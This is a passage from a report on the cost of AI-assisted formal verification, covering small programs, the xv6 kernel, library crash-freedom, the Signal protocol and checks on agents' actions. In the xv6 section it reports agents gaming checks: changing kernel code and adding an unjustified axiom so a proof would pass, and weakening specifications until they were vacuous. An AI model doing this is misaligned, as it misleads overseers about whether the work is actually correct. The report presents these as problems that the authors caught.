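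An unverified program costs $0.25, while a verified one costs $1.67 because it also needs a specification and a proof. In its better run, the agent wrote a defensible specification and completed the proof for 145 of the 161 problems, so each success cost about $1.85. If nearly all the unverified programs are correct, which seems plausible because the agent found few faults in its programs, a verified program costs roughly 7 times as much as an unverified one. Using the mean cost of proving instead of the median raises this to about 12. That is probably too high, because it still uses the median cost of writing programs, and the unknown mean is likely higher.

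The estimate is crude because medians don't strictly add up and the proving figure also covers proofs that two specifications are equivalent. A larger problem is that the $0.25 baseline is the price of an agent working in a Lean project with Lean tools. Someone who doesn't want a proof would probably ask for a Python function in a single call. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* lists a price of $15 per million output tokens for Sonnet 4.5, so a 500-token answer costs less than a cent, leaving aside the prompt and any hidden reasoning. The verified program costs more than 200 times as much as that answer.

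Both factors are for the same two-dollar program. For cheap tasks, the difference in dollars is more informative than the ratio, which can be very large just because unverified code costs almost nothing.

Other measurements of proving alone mostly fall in the same range. Yao and colleagues, like Serbanuta and colleagues, started from finished programs, so their figures don't include writing the programs. Yao and colleagues' system, CoCo-Prover, chooses at each step of a proof whether to use automatic tactics, call a model or state a new lemma.

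| Source | Tasks | System | Proved | Mean cost per proof | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | CLEVER, Lean | CoCo-Prover with GPT-5.6 Terra | 161 of 161 | $0.62 | not given |
| Yao and colleagues | VERINA, Lean | the same | 189 of 189 | $1.30 | not given |
| Yao and colleagues | AlgoVeri, Lean | the same | 69 of 77 | $1.08, without failures | not given |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | VeriContest theorems, Lean | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,325 of 1,325 | $1.35 | 3.4 minutes |
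| Serbanuta and colleagues | the same theorems | GPT-6 Luna, then Opus 5.5 | 1,325 of 1,325 | $0.48 | 32 minutes |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | 50 VeriContest problems with the longest proofs, Verus | Claude Opus 5.5 | 49 of 50 | $1.12 | 6.1 minutes |

The cost of requiring proofs includes failed searches, because someone has to pay for them. On AlgoVeri, CoCo-Prover spent $74.60 on the 69 problems it solved. It could also have spent up to $30 on each of the eight it did not solve, so the true cost per success is between $1.08 and about $4.60. Yao and colleagues deliberately leave failures out, because a system that gives up early or cheats spends little on the problems where an honest proof is expensive. Their method is sensible for comparing two provers on the problems both can solve.

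Harder problems cost more, but the increase was smaller than might be expected. When Serbanuta and colleagues grouped the theorems by estimated difficulty, the median cost rose from $0.87 in the easiest group to $2.63 in the hardest, and the median time rose from 2.4 to 8.6 minutes. But the benchmark had already excluded the problems that were hardest to verify.

The choice of model made a larger difference. On the ten theorems that Serbanuta and colleagues gave to nine models, Claude Fable 5.1 cost between $3.59 and $7.97 per proof, depending on the reasoning-effort setting, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost between $0.39 and $0.49. Both models proved all ten at every setting.

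Since the checker reveals every failure, it is also safe to try a cheap model first. When Serbanuta and colleagues started with GPT-6 Luna and gave only its failures to Opus 5.5, the recorded cost fell from $1,792 to $643, although some of Luna's sessions have no recorded cost. The theorems that Luna failed to prove cost about 9% more than if Opus had started on them, but Luna's successes saved far more. However, the median proof took 32 minutes instead of about three, partly because of interruptions in the run. A user waiting for a proof might prefer to pay the extra dollar to have Opus start on it.

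The studies above mostly leave out human time. An engineer paid $60 an hour who spends ten minutes reading a specification adds $10, several times the cost of the proof. As models get cheaper, human time will make up a larger share of the overhead.

### The same model with and without verification

Vempaty and colleagues come closest to a matched comparison of success rates. In their bare version, Claude Opus 4.7 received the problem and returned a program in one call. In their own system, VCG, seven agents built on the same model planned the program, wrote specifications and code in Dafny, repaired the proofs and translated the result into the target language. Both versions produced ten programs per problem, which were run on the same hidden tests.

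The verified pipeline scored 3 to 5 percentage points lower than the bare model in Rust. In Python, *VCG*, Emergence AI's own account of its system, reports a loss of 14 to 16 points on three test sets. On the largest of these, LiveCodeBench v6, VCG passed 66.9% of the time, which implies a pass rate of 81% to 83% for the bare model.

In the overhead formula, that difference contributes a factor of only about 1.2. Neither account gives the other factor, the cost of one VCG run divided by the cost of one bare call. If each of the seven agents calls the model at least once, that ratio is probably seven or more, which would make the overhead at least eight. No published study seems to report both versions' costs with the same model, tasks, hidden tests and budget, so the overhead factor for small programs remains an estimate.

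Even the factor of 1.2 understates the extra effort of requiring proofs, because VCG delivers unverified Python when it cannot complete a proof. On LiveCodeBench, VCG verified the main component for 85% of the problems, and a strict proof requirement would count the rest as failures. The Rust experiments allow this stricter count. On the basic exercises, 46% of attempts produced a fully verified program that passed the hidden tests, compared with only 19% on the LeetCode problems. One success therefore took about two attempts on the basic exercises and five on the LeetCode problems.

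It is less clear why the verified programs failed more often. Emergence AI mainly blames specifications that didn't match the problem, since the program must then meet the wrong requirement to be proved correct. It also suspects that the bare model remembered some of the published problems. On hard LiveCodeBench problems dated after mid-2024, which the model was less likely to have seen, the gap narrowed by 9.4 points. Vempaty and colleagues caution that the two versions differ in too many ways to identify a cause. The bare model made only one call. With the budget of seven agents, it could have written tests and repaired its own code, and the gap might well have been larger.

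### Length of the proof and speed of the program

The largest-element function shows how much the amount of proof depends on the tool. The Dafny version shown earlier has three lines of invariants for six lines of program, while the Lean version has 19 lines of proof for a three-line function.

Larger functions in Lean can need much more proof. One VeriContest problem is to reverse the digits of a number and check that the result fits in 32 bits. The program is a short loop, and Opus 5.5 took about two minutes to add the roughly 150 lines of Lean that prove it correct.

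The way a program is written also affects how hard it is to prove correct. Li, Yang and colleagues compare two ways to write the largest-element function in Lean. One is recursive, like the version above, and its proof follows the two conditions directly. The other uses a library function that carries the largest value so far along the list. It is shorter, but its proof needs a more general lemma about any starting value. Their system plans the program and the proof together so that the model notices this extra proof work before committing to a design. In one AlgoVeri task, deleting an entry from a kind of balanced search tree, a system that wrote the program before the proof produced 6,344 lines without finishing the proof. With a joint plan, the model finished in 1,105 lines and about 34 minutes. On the most expensive quarter of tasks, planning reduced cost by 3% to 40% compared with the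 cheaper alternative.

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) measures somewhat larger programs. In the language it presents, people write only specifications, and a model supplies a Dafny program and its proofs. The model must also prove that the specification allows exactly one output for every valid input, so the proofs establish more than usual. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each implemented three specifications. The table gives line counts for their first complete versions.

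| Program | Specification | Fable 5.1: code | Fable 5.1: proof | GPT-6 Astra: code | GPT-6 Astra: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 303 | 929 | 76 | 348 |
| Text compressor | 81 | 448 | 2,339 | 72 | 206 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 257 | 655 | 187 | 395 |

The proofs had two to five times as many lines as the code. This ratio is a poor measure of cost, because a model can lower it by writing longer code, and because models differ in how much proof they write. For the compressor, Fable 5.1 wrote eleven times as much proof as GPT-6 Astra from the same specification. Most of Fable's effort went into showing that no other encoding would be shorter. The compressor took Fable six hours and $236.

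Fable 5.1 took 21 hours and cost $1,026 to produce the three programs, including a round of optimisation. GPT-6 Astra took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47, but its programs were much slower. After optimisation, Fable's solver took 0.13 seconds on the hardest Sudoku puzzles, while Astra's took 47.8 seconds. Astra's first compressor crashed on every large input because it ran out of stack memory, which Dafny's proofs do not cover.

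If the comparison had recorded only the cost of getting a proof accepted, Astra's work would have looked about 20 times better. These figures don't show how much speed is lost by requiring a proof, because both programs were verified and Henniger and colleagues did not have the models write unverified versions. The optimisation round suggests that verified programs can be fast if someone pays for both the proofs and the speed. Fable's interpreter became four times as fast on a test of a billion steps, with every proof still accepted. That round cost $666 for the three programs, more than writing them had cost, and most of it went on the interpreter.

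### Errors that someone pays for later

An obvious objection to all these factors is that unverified code seems to take less effort only because its errors are dealt with later. In the first worked example, 10% of the unverified programs were wrong. Dividing by 0.9 assumes that somebody notices the wrong ones immediately and without effort. When proofs are required, the checker does part of the work of finding wrong programs, which might otherwise go into use.

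The objection can be made exact. Let *C*ᵤ and *C*ᵥ be the costs of delivering an unverified and a verified program, *e*ᵤ and *e*ᵥ the chances that each contains an error that matters, and *L* the average loss from such an error. Verification is worth its price when

*L* > (*C*ᵥ − *C*ᵤ) / (*e*ᵤ − *e*ᵥ),

provided that verified programs really are wrong less often.

In the example, an unverified program delivered without further checks is wrong 10% of the time, and a verified program costs 20 times as much. If the verified program is never wrong, verification saves money when an error costs more than 19 / 0.1, or 190, times the price of an unverified attempt. At $0.25 per attempt, this is $47.50. A bug in a payment system can easily cost more than that, but a bug in a script that someone runs once and deletes probably won't.

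The result depends heavily on how many verified programs are still wrong. If 5% are wrong because their specifications are weak, the threshold doubles to $95. If they are wrong as often as unverified programs, no loss is large enough to justify the proof. This is a real possibility, since 11% to 15% of the fully verified Rust programs in Vempaty and colleagues' study failed hidden tests. The bare model's failure rate on those same problems is unpublished. Its average over all problems can't be used instead, because the problems on which verification succeeded were probably easier.

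The measured error rate also depends on how thoroughly the programs are tested. On programs from the same runs, VCG passed the original HumanEval tests 94.4% of the time but passed an extended version, with about 80 times as many tests, only 81.3% of the time, so its apparent error rate more than tripled.

To compare costs at equal reliability, an experimenter would also pay for the model to find errors in its unverified programs. The model could write tests, review the code, or produce several independent programs and look for disagreements, until its unverified programs failed as rarely as the verified ones on a large hidden test set. The experimenter would then compare the total costs. Measuring rare errors takes many tests. If a program passes *n* random tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing that it fails on fewer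 than one in a thousand inputs takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Running 3,000 tests on a small function is quick, but knowing the right answers is harder. A specification helps with this even without a proof. For a function that returns the largest element of a list, a program can check on any number of random lists that the returned value is in the list and that no element exceeds it. An experiment should therefore include a third version, in which the model writes a specification and tests the program against it but proves nothing. In the price list from CLEVER, the specification and program cost about $0.50 and the proof another $1.17. The third version would show what that $1.17 buys beyond the benefit of stating the requirement precisely.

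How much a proof adds over testing depends largely on who chooses the inputs. If they arrive more or less at random, a failure rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable, and testing may be the better choice. If an attacker chooses them, the average failure rate hardly matters, because the attacker will look for an input that fails. A proof rules out that failure as long as the specification covers the input.

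## Measuring the extra effort for whole systems

A proof of a small function costs about a dollar, but multiplying that figure by the number of functions in a large system doesn't give the cost of verifying the whole system. The functions share data, run at the same time and depend on hardware, so someone has to work out what must stay true of the whole system while they run. Until recently this took experts years, and many attempts covered only part of a system.

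Operating-system kernels have the longest record of verification. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, trace it back to the 1970s, when researchers verified designs or parts of implementations. Kit, the first kernel with a machine-checked proof of its implementation, ran on a small idealised processor without interrupts or devices. Later, the seL4 project proved a complete small kernel correct, first for its C code and then for the compiled program. The verified version runs on a single processor core, and its proof does not cover devices that write directly to memory. The Verisoft XT project tried to verify Microsoft's Hyper-V but did not complete the proofs. Most verified kernels were designed or redesigned for verification.

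Kaashoek and Zeldovich used AI agents to verify a kernel not designed for verification. The work took 102 days, including building the logical framework from scratch. They also kept unusually full records, which makes their project the best evidence so far on how much effort it takes to verify a whole system.

### The xv6 kernel and its theorem

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly, runs programs on up to eight cores at once, and has a file system designed to survive power cuts. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their results about the compiled kernel, which has 8,725 machine instructions. They used the official model of RISC-V, an open processor design, and added their own model of memory, devices and power failures.

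Their main theorem limits what can appear on the console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the system may print only "hello world" or one of a few listed error messages. This requires the kernel to load the right program from disk, keep programs out of one another's memory and recover its files after a crash, regardless of the order of events on the eight cores. The theorem also covers several other commands and ways of combining them. Even when a user runs an unverified program, the kernel's own data stays consistent.

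The theorem limits what the system may print but doesn't guarantee that it prints anything, so a kernel that froze at startup would satisfy it. Running xv6 shows that it doesn't freeze at startup. The theorem also doesn't rule out secrets leaking from one program to another.

Such a proof is hard mainly because many things happen at once. Suppose two cores each add one to a shared counter that holds 5. Both may read 5 and write 6, so one addition is lost. Kernels prevent this with a lock, which only one core can hold at a time. In the proof method, concurrent separation logic, the proof of a function may rely on the counter's value only while the function owns the counter. A free lock owns the counter. A function that acquires the lock receives ownership and gives it back on release. Two functions can never own the counter at the same time, so an agent can prove each function correct almost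 as if nothing else were running. The final theorem then requires all the ownership claims to be consistent with one another.

This is what made the work divisible. Kaashoek and Zeldovich could give different functions to different agents, which worked at the same time.

### What the project used

Most of the figures below come from the logs of Claude Code, the coding agent that Kaashoek and Zeldovich used. About 9% of the sessions are missing, so the counts of agent activity are somewhat low.

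| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 102 days |
| Prompts typed by the two authors | 6,058, with 160,091 words in total |
| Agent sessions | 492, which started 2,765 further runs |
| Agents' running time | 2,153 hours |
| Tokens written | 235 million |
| Tokens read | 174 billion, nearly all from a cache |
| Claude subscriptions | less than $3,000 |

The subscriptions cost about 45 cents per line of kernel code. They were flat-rate, so someone paying by the token might pay far more. At a hypothetical ten cents per million cached tokens, reading those tokens alone would cost about $17,000. The authors also rented several large cloud machines to check the proofs.

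Nobody recorded the human hours. If each prompt took five minutes, including reading what the agent had done, the two authors spent about 500 hours. At the $60 an hour assumed earlier for an engineer, this is about $30,000, or ten times the price of the subscriptions. Even if the five-minute guess is off by a factor of two, the authors' time would still cost more than the subscriptions.

The overhead factor for small programs has no counterpart here, because xv6 already existed and the agents never wrote an unverified kernel for comparison.

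### What the agents couldn't do alone

Half of the prompts had 13 words or fewer, and a typical one asked an agent to finish the proof of a specific function. The long prompts settled design questions. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found that the agents were good at proving a function once its specification and ownership rules were clear, but poor at inventing the concepts that make a specification manageable.

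For the file system, for example, the agents first specified every operation by its effect on the raw contents of disk blocks. The specifications became long and fragile, and the agents could not finish the proofs. The authors then had the agents define files, directories and the records that describe them, and state the specifications in those terms. With these new specifications, the agents completed the work.

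On other tasks, an agent would waste days adding lemmas, cases and definitions without getting closer to the theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich attributed this to their own incomplete understanding of the problem they had set. Each time, they stopped the agent, discarded its work and started again with a more precise goal. Three parts of the project, including recovering files after a crash, took three attempts.

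Review by other agents sometimes helped too. One agent spent about two days revising its design for the proof of the buffer cache, which keeps copies of disk blocks in memory. Asking it to step back didn't help. The authors then had two other agents review the design, and the three passed it back and forth about ten times in a few hours. The original agent finished the proof about two hours later.

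An agent couldn't prove that `ialloc`, a function that finds a free record on disk for a new file, was correct. On one attempt, it changed the kernel's code so that the proof would work, and on another, it added an axiom that assumed the missing fact. The authors noticed the code change because the agent had no permission to alter the official version, and they noticed the axiom because an automatic report listed every axiom behind the main theorem. The correctness statement was unprovable because of a bug in a different function, which the agent had not spotted. If either shortcut had been accepted, the kernel would have been declared verified with the bug still in it.

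### Finding the right specifications

Changing existing specifications was the slowest work. When Kaashoek and Zeldovich began the proof about `echo hello world`, their specifications of the kernel's services were slightly too weak. They had to strengthen one, repair the proofs that depended on it and try again. Each round took about an hour and usually exposed only one more problem.

At first, each function's specification and proof were in the same file. Agents would change the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until the specification was vacuous. The authors then split each function's material into four files for the specification, the machine code, the proof, and the code joining that proof to those of the functions it called. This gave the agents a clear rule about which files to leave alone.

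A weak specification in the middle of a large proof usually does little harm. If a function's specification is too weak, the proof of some other function that relies on it will fail, and the main theorem will remain unproved. People can therefore skim most intermediate specifications, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did, but the top-level theorems have no such protection.

One of those theorems, which was supposed to establish that files stay consistent through a crash, was vacuous for some time. Towards the end of the kernel proof, the authors asked an agent to archive the notes on finished projects, expecting that to be all of them. The agent replied that crash safety wasn't finished. The theorem assumed that the disk held a fresh copy of the original files after every reboot, so it established nothing about the state a crash leaves the disk in. An agent had written this down in a design document,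 as one point in a long list of details, but the authors hadn't read that far.

Reading the final statements carefully is therefore part of the extra effort, and for xv6 there is a lot to read. The console theorem relies on 4,627 lines of definitions, more than two-thirds the length of the kernel itself, plus 21,212 lines for the official processor model. Only 1,591 of the 4,627 lines describe what the console may show. Nearly all the others describe memory and devices, and people could reuse many of them for another kernel.

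Kaashoek and Zeldovich also tested their model of the machine. They ran 77 short test programs on an emulator and, where the hardware allowed, on a physical circuit board and a simulated processor. They found 35 discrepancies with the model, most of which didn't matter to xv6. One that did matter involved the disk, which always handled requests in order in the model but sometimes rearranged them in the emulator. Correcting the model required changing the disk driver's proof.

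### Why 240 lines of proof per line of code is a poor measure

The complete Rocq development has 1,597,440 lines, or about 240 for each of the kernel's 6,657 lines of code, but this ratio depends heavily on what one counts.

| Lines counted | Number | Per line of kernel code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in Rocq | 1,597,440 | 240 |
| Written by agents, without tool-generated files | 1,266,274 | 190 |
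| Written by agents about the kernel itself | 724,667 | 109 |
| Proofs of the kernel's functions only | 445,970 | 67 |

The difference between 240 and 109 comes from tool-generated files, the reusable framework and the proofs about programs such as the shell. Someone verifying a second kernel on the same processor would not have to write the framework again.

When people typed proofs by hand, the number of lines gave a rough idea of how long they had worked. On xv6, the agents wrote about eight lines for every word Kaashoek and Zeldovich typed. People writing proofs by hand like short commands that search for the next step automatically. Kaashoek and Zeldovich deliberately made some proofs longer by having agents replace many of these commands with the exact steps, which Rocq checks faster and agents can easily write out.

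The clearest evidence comes from a Lean translation of everything, which the authors asked an agent to produce after the project was finished. The Lean version had about half as many lines, and its proofs took about a fifth of the time to check. Using the Lean line count, the ratio drops to about 120 for the same kernel and much the same theorems. The translation needed some supervision, but far less than the original work.

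Length still affects computing time. A full check of the Rocq version takes 81 minutes on a machine with 24 cores, and 17 of those minutes go to confirming which axioms the main theorem uses. In the small-program experiments by Sosso and colleagues, the checker and other tools accounted for only a fifth of the elapsed time. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich say the agents spent substantial time waiting for Rocq, and they had to write a tool that rechecked only the changed part of a long file.

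### The bugs

The project uncovered 13 bugs. Ten were in the kernel and one was in `grep`, a program for searching text. The other two were in the official RISC-V model and the tool that translates it into Lean, both of which the project relied on.

A timing bug caused the trouble with `ialloc`. When a program deleted a file, the kernel marked the file's record on disk as free slightly before it had finished with the record. In that interval, a second program could create a new file using the same record and then delete it. The kernel would then never free the record, and the space would stay lost until the next reboot. A test would expose the bug only if two programs happened to interleave in exactly this way.

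Other bugs were simpler. A request to kill process number 0, which doesn't exist, marked an empty slot in the process table, so a later process died as soon as it started. After loading a new program, the kernel didn't clear the processor's cache of recent instructions, so the processor could run leftovers from an earlier program. xv6 also relied on a setting that its usual emulator turns on by default, contrary to the RISC-V specification, so it would have failed on hardware that follows the specification.

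One bug was found only when the parts of the kernel were combined. Two parts wrote to the console, one for users' programs and one for the kernel's own messages. The agents had proved each part correct separately, but both proofs assumed exclusive ownership of the same device, so they could not both be used in the main theorem. The two parts could write at the same time and overflow the device's buffer. A high success rate on single functions would not reveal this kind of error.

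Requiring a proof also meant removing a feature from xv6. The original kernel could list the running processes when a user pressed Control-P, and it ignored the locks so that students could still get a listing from a kernel they had broken. Apart from removing this feature and fixing bugs, Kaashoek and Zeldovich changed little, and in several awkward cases they required the agents to prove the code as it was.

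### Keeping the proofs up to date

Unless someone maintains a proof, it soon applies only to an old version of the program. xv6 is an extreme case because its proofs are about the compiled kernel. Changing one line of C can move functions to new addresses and make the compiler choose different instructions, which breaks proofs throughout the project. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to repair all the broken proofs after each compilation.

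Agents repaired the proofs after 26 updates. For the 25 updates with surviving logs, the median repair took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts. Those 25 repairs took 39.5 hours in total, or 1.8% of the agents' time on the project. The agents became faster partly by writing scripts that adjusted addresses throughout the proofs, so they didn't have to reason about each broken step.

Repair times varied widely around the median, from two minutes to 12.2 hours. In the slowest repair, the C code had gained a new check, so a specification had to change as well as the addresses. Updates to the processor model also varied, taking from 0.8 to 10.9 hours. Repairs therefore take little time when the code is only recompiled, and longer when the software's behavior changes. A product that gains new features every week would need more of these longer repairs than xv6 did.

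Microsoft's experience with a live product is encouraging. A June presentation by the Lean project, Lean (2026), describes the verification of SymCrypt, Microsoft's main cryptographic library, which the company is rewriting in Rust. A tool translates the Rust code into Lean, and engineers don't have to write in a special style to suit the proofs. They keep adding optimisations for particular processors, and the proofs adapt. Son Ho, who works on the project, said, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." This is a remark, not a measurement, but it runs against the usual complaint that verifying code takes longer than writing it.

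### Crash-freedom for 123 libraries

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) appeared eleven days after the latest revision of the xv6 paper and has a much broader result. It reports that Claude, in a collaboration with the formal methods company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The libraries come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

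Fuzzing needs an entry point, a small piece of code that takes arbitrary data and passes it to the library. This gave Anthropic and Theorem a ready-made statement to prove, namely that no data passed this way crashes the library. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 megabytes, on a modelled RISC-V processor running a model of Linux.

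A program meets this property if it exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The property is useful because attackers often take over programs through memory errors, but it is weak because it doesn't require correct output. An image-reading library that returned a grey square for every photograph would pass, as long as it never crashed.

This weakness also made the project practical on such a scale. "Does not crash" means much the same for every library, so people don't need to work out what each one is for. Discovering the specifications was the slowest part of the work on xv6, and using a shared property avoids most of that step.

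Smith (2026) reports 180 million lines of proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, or nearly 1.5 million per library. That is roughly as many as in the whole xv6 project in Rocq, for a much weaker property. Line count is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, because by that measure proving that one library doesn't crash would be about as hard as verifying an operating system.

### AlphaProof Code and Signal

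In November 2026, Google DeepMind applied its AlphaProof Code agents to the software behind Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes a Lean proof of the core cryptographic protections, down to the machine instructions. People had long studied the protocol's design, but a coding mistake can make even a sound design fail. A proof about the compiled program addresses that risk.

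The division of labour resembles the one on xv6. Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code* that, over four weeks, human experts decided what to prove and agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model wrote the proofs. DeepMind itself estimates that such work used to take expert teams years.

DeepMind also tested whether insecure code would violate its specification. It put two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure, which is much stronger evidence than failing to find a proof that it was secure. The proofs also show that the specification is not so weak that any program would meet it, though two bugs are a small sample.

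The reported sizes differ. Kohli and Chaudhuri's summary gives over three million lines of proof, Schock over six million, and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) about 6.5 million. The larger figures may include definitions or generated files, as those for xv6 do, but the difference matters little for judging effort.

The share that people had to review matters more. Schock puts it at about 1% of the code base. If this means 1% of the Lean code, that is between 30,000 and 65,000 lines, which would take one person weeks to read carefully.

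EconoTimes also reports that the proof covers only a small program built to exercise one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal, the library that Signal uses. Group chats, for instance, fall outside that description.

### What proofs give back

Some of the effort comes back later, because people can change or speed up verified code with less fear of breaking it.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich saw this when they corrected the bug that lost file records. Their fix handled records in a way that no other part of the file system did, and they worried that it might break something they hadn't thought of. After the agents proved the kernel correct with the fix in place, Kaashoek and Zeldovich were confident enough to put it into the official version of xv6. The proofs also revealed checks that the kernel didn't need, such as a test on the number of arguments to a program, which another function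 had already made. The redundant test was also slightly wrong.

Verifying the compiled program also lets people use an ordinary optimising compiler without trusting it. At one point, xv6 divides the distance between two addresses by 360. Division is slow, so the compiler GCC does something cleverer. It uses the fact that 360 is 8 × 45. Shifting the number right by three binary digits divides it by 8. GCC then multiplies the result by a constant *M*, chosen so that

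45 × *M* leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2⁶⁴.

The processor keeps only the lowest 64 binary digits of the product. If the number is 45 × *k*, the result is exactly *k*, so the multiplication divides the number by 45. If the number isn't a multiple of 45, the result is wrong. The trick is safe here because the distance is always a multiple of 360, and the xv6 proof confirms that the resulting instructions are correct.

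Speed is sometimes the main reason to use verified code. The Lean project's presentation mentions SampCert, a verified library that generates the random noise used to hide individuals' data in published statistics. For one important kind of noise, it is more than twice as fast as diffprivlib, an unverified library. Amazon uses SampCert in a commercial service. It is unclear how much of the speed is due to the proofs, since the libraries differ in other ways. But errors in this kind of code are hard to notice in the output, so a programmer without a proof has good reason to avoid clever shortcuts.

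These gains depend on how much of the underlying software the proof covers. In the case of lean-zip, the compression library, the fault was in the software that ran the verified program. A proof about machine instructions, like the one for xv6, doesn't rely on a compiler, but it still relies on the processor behaving like its model. SampCert's developers bypass Lean's compiler and use their own translator, which users then have to trust instead.

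### Comparing the results

All three large projects of autumn 2026 produced more than a million lines of proof, but they proved quite different things.

| Software | What the proof establishes | What it leaves open | Reported lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| xv6 kernel and a few programs | the kernel's data stays consistent, and certain commands print only permitted output | whether the system ever responds, and whether programs can learn one another's secrets | 1.6 million |
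| 123 open-source libraries | 239 entry points exit normally on inputs under 64 megabytes | whether the libraries' results are right | 180 million |
| Signal messaging program | selected security guarantees for one-to-one messages | the rest of libsignal | 3 to 6.5 million |

Of the three results, the xv6 result gives the strongest description of what its software does, and it took the most documented human guidance. The library result covers by far the most software and needed the least knowledge of what each program is for. Neither result shows that agents can now prove full correctness for hundreds of libraries at a time.

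These are also published successes, so they don't give a success rate. Claude's 123 libraries would be a success rate of about 95% if it had attempted 130, but only 12% if it had attempted 1,000. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both sell the models that did the work, which gives them a reason to publicise what went well. The academic project isn't fully separate from the industrial ones either, since Zeldovich also co-wrote Anthropic's report.

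The choice of software also favours success. xv6 is small enough to teach in a university course, and its verifiers could change the official version when they found a bug. The OSS-Fuzz libraries came with entry points that already defined what to test, and Signal's protocol had a precise design. A hospital's booking system or a word processor has none of these advantages, and people would probably spend longer deciding what to prove about it.

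This problem affects the xv6 paper least, because Kaashoek and Zeldovich describe their discarded attempts as well as the final proof. On the parts that took three attempts, it was people who recognised that the agents were making no progress and worked out what to ask for next.

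## What changes when the thing to be proved safe is an action

Unlike the kernel, the libraries and Signal's protocol, most of what people want from an AI agent doesn't come with something exact to prove. An agent deletes files, changes bookings, moves money and writes to people. Each action is often a single short step, but it can still be hard to prove safe, because someone has to state which results are acceptable and describe everything the action may affect.

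### Five differences between programs and actions

A program's specification relates its inputs to its outputs, and for a program that finds the largest element of a list, two conditions cover everything a caller needs. People judge an action by its consequences, which have no natural end point. Some organisations already have written rules for actions that are close to formal. The benchmark τ²-bench, for example, has written policies for agents that serve simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) translates these policies into 45 Lean rules, totalling 583 lines, for the agents' 43 tools, which are operations an agent can request, such as refunding an order. The rules cover only what a check on tool calls can enforce, which would exclude a rule about tone. Models often omit requirements when they specify programs. They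 will probably omit more from policies, which usually lack the long lists of right and wrong outputs that exposed weak specifications of programs.

A proof also needs a model of whatever the program or action affects. For a program, the designers of the language or processor have fixed what each instruction does, and people can test a model of that behavior against real or simulated machines, as Kaashoek and Zeldovich did for xv6. If an action affects only other software, people can test a model of that software in much the same way. They can't test a model of a customer this way, because nobody can return the customer to the same starting state and try again.

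Time matters more when proving actions safe than when proving programs correct. Someone can spend days proving a program correct before anyone runs it, but an agent's user is waiting, and the facts may change during the search. A proof that a seat is free is useless if another passenger books it first. But proving one action acceptable can be much easier than proving a program correct, because the proof covers one known state instead of every possible input. Sankar and colleagues wrote a search that takes a call their policy has rejected, looks for a similar call and proves that the policy allows it. For instance, it might change a refund call to use the original payment method instead of another card. Of 252 recorded rejections caused by a wrong value in the call, the search found an acceptable version for 88, in a median of 2 milliseconds.

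A failed search for a proof does no harm, whether the proof is about a program or an action, and the agent can try again. The two differ when a proof has been accepted but the specification or the model was wrong. A programmer can withdraw and correct a faulty program, but an agent can't take back a message it has sent. Repeating an action can also be a mistake. If a payment request gets no answer, the agent doesn't know whether the money has moved, and a second request may pay twice. LEANGUARD therefore records each call before sending it and keeps a single-use operation blocked while its outcome is unknown.

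A proof about a program is reusable. Once someone has proved a sorting function correct, they can run it a billion times without another proof, whereas a proof that one refund is acceptable covers only that refund. Most systems that check agents' actions avoid writing a new proof for each action by proving something more general in advance.

### Deleting files

Suppose a company's access policy lets an agent delete a file only if the file is in a temporary folder, the agent created it and it is more than 30 days old. Before a command runs, the agent would have to prove, for every file *f*:

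if the command removes *f*, then *f* is in the folder, the agent created *f*, and *f* is more than 30 days old.

The file system's records are enough to check the three conditions on *f*. Working out which files the command removes is harder, because a command can start a script that removes files that aren't named in the command.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) avoids having to predict a command's effects by running the command on a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes stay in that layer, and a proxy holds back its network requests. The system records what the command asks the operating system to do and works out which files it read, wrote or deleted. It makes the changes permanent only if a policy written in Lean allows them.

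A command can be acceptable at one moment and forbidden the next. In the paper's example, an agent may upload a harmless status report but must not send out a confidential inventory. If the agent copies the inventory into the report, the same upload command leaks it. Tether therefore labels files by sensitivity and passes the labels along with each copy. When a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats data as having moved between them, even if none did. This blocks some harmless actions, but Tether doesn't have to track exactly what the program did.

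On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether blocked every attack whose effects it could trace, with false-positive rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. That result excludes attacks that worked through a database or a background process, which Tether can block entirely but can't trace in detail. It also excludes attacks that broke no rule about files, data or privileges.

A proof that an action is safe can only show that the action meets the policy's terms. For example, a checker can establish that a file is 31 days old, but it can't rule out that someone will need the file tomorrow.

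### Changing a production database

A production database is the live one that a business depends on. Take one that holds bank accounts, and let *I* be the condition that no balance is negative and that the balances add up to a recorded total. A change *T* preserves this condition if, for every state *d* of the database,

*I*(*d*) implies *I*(*T*(*d*)).

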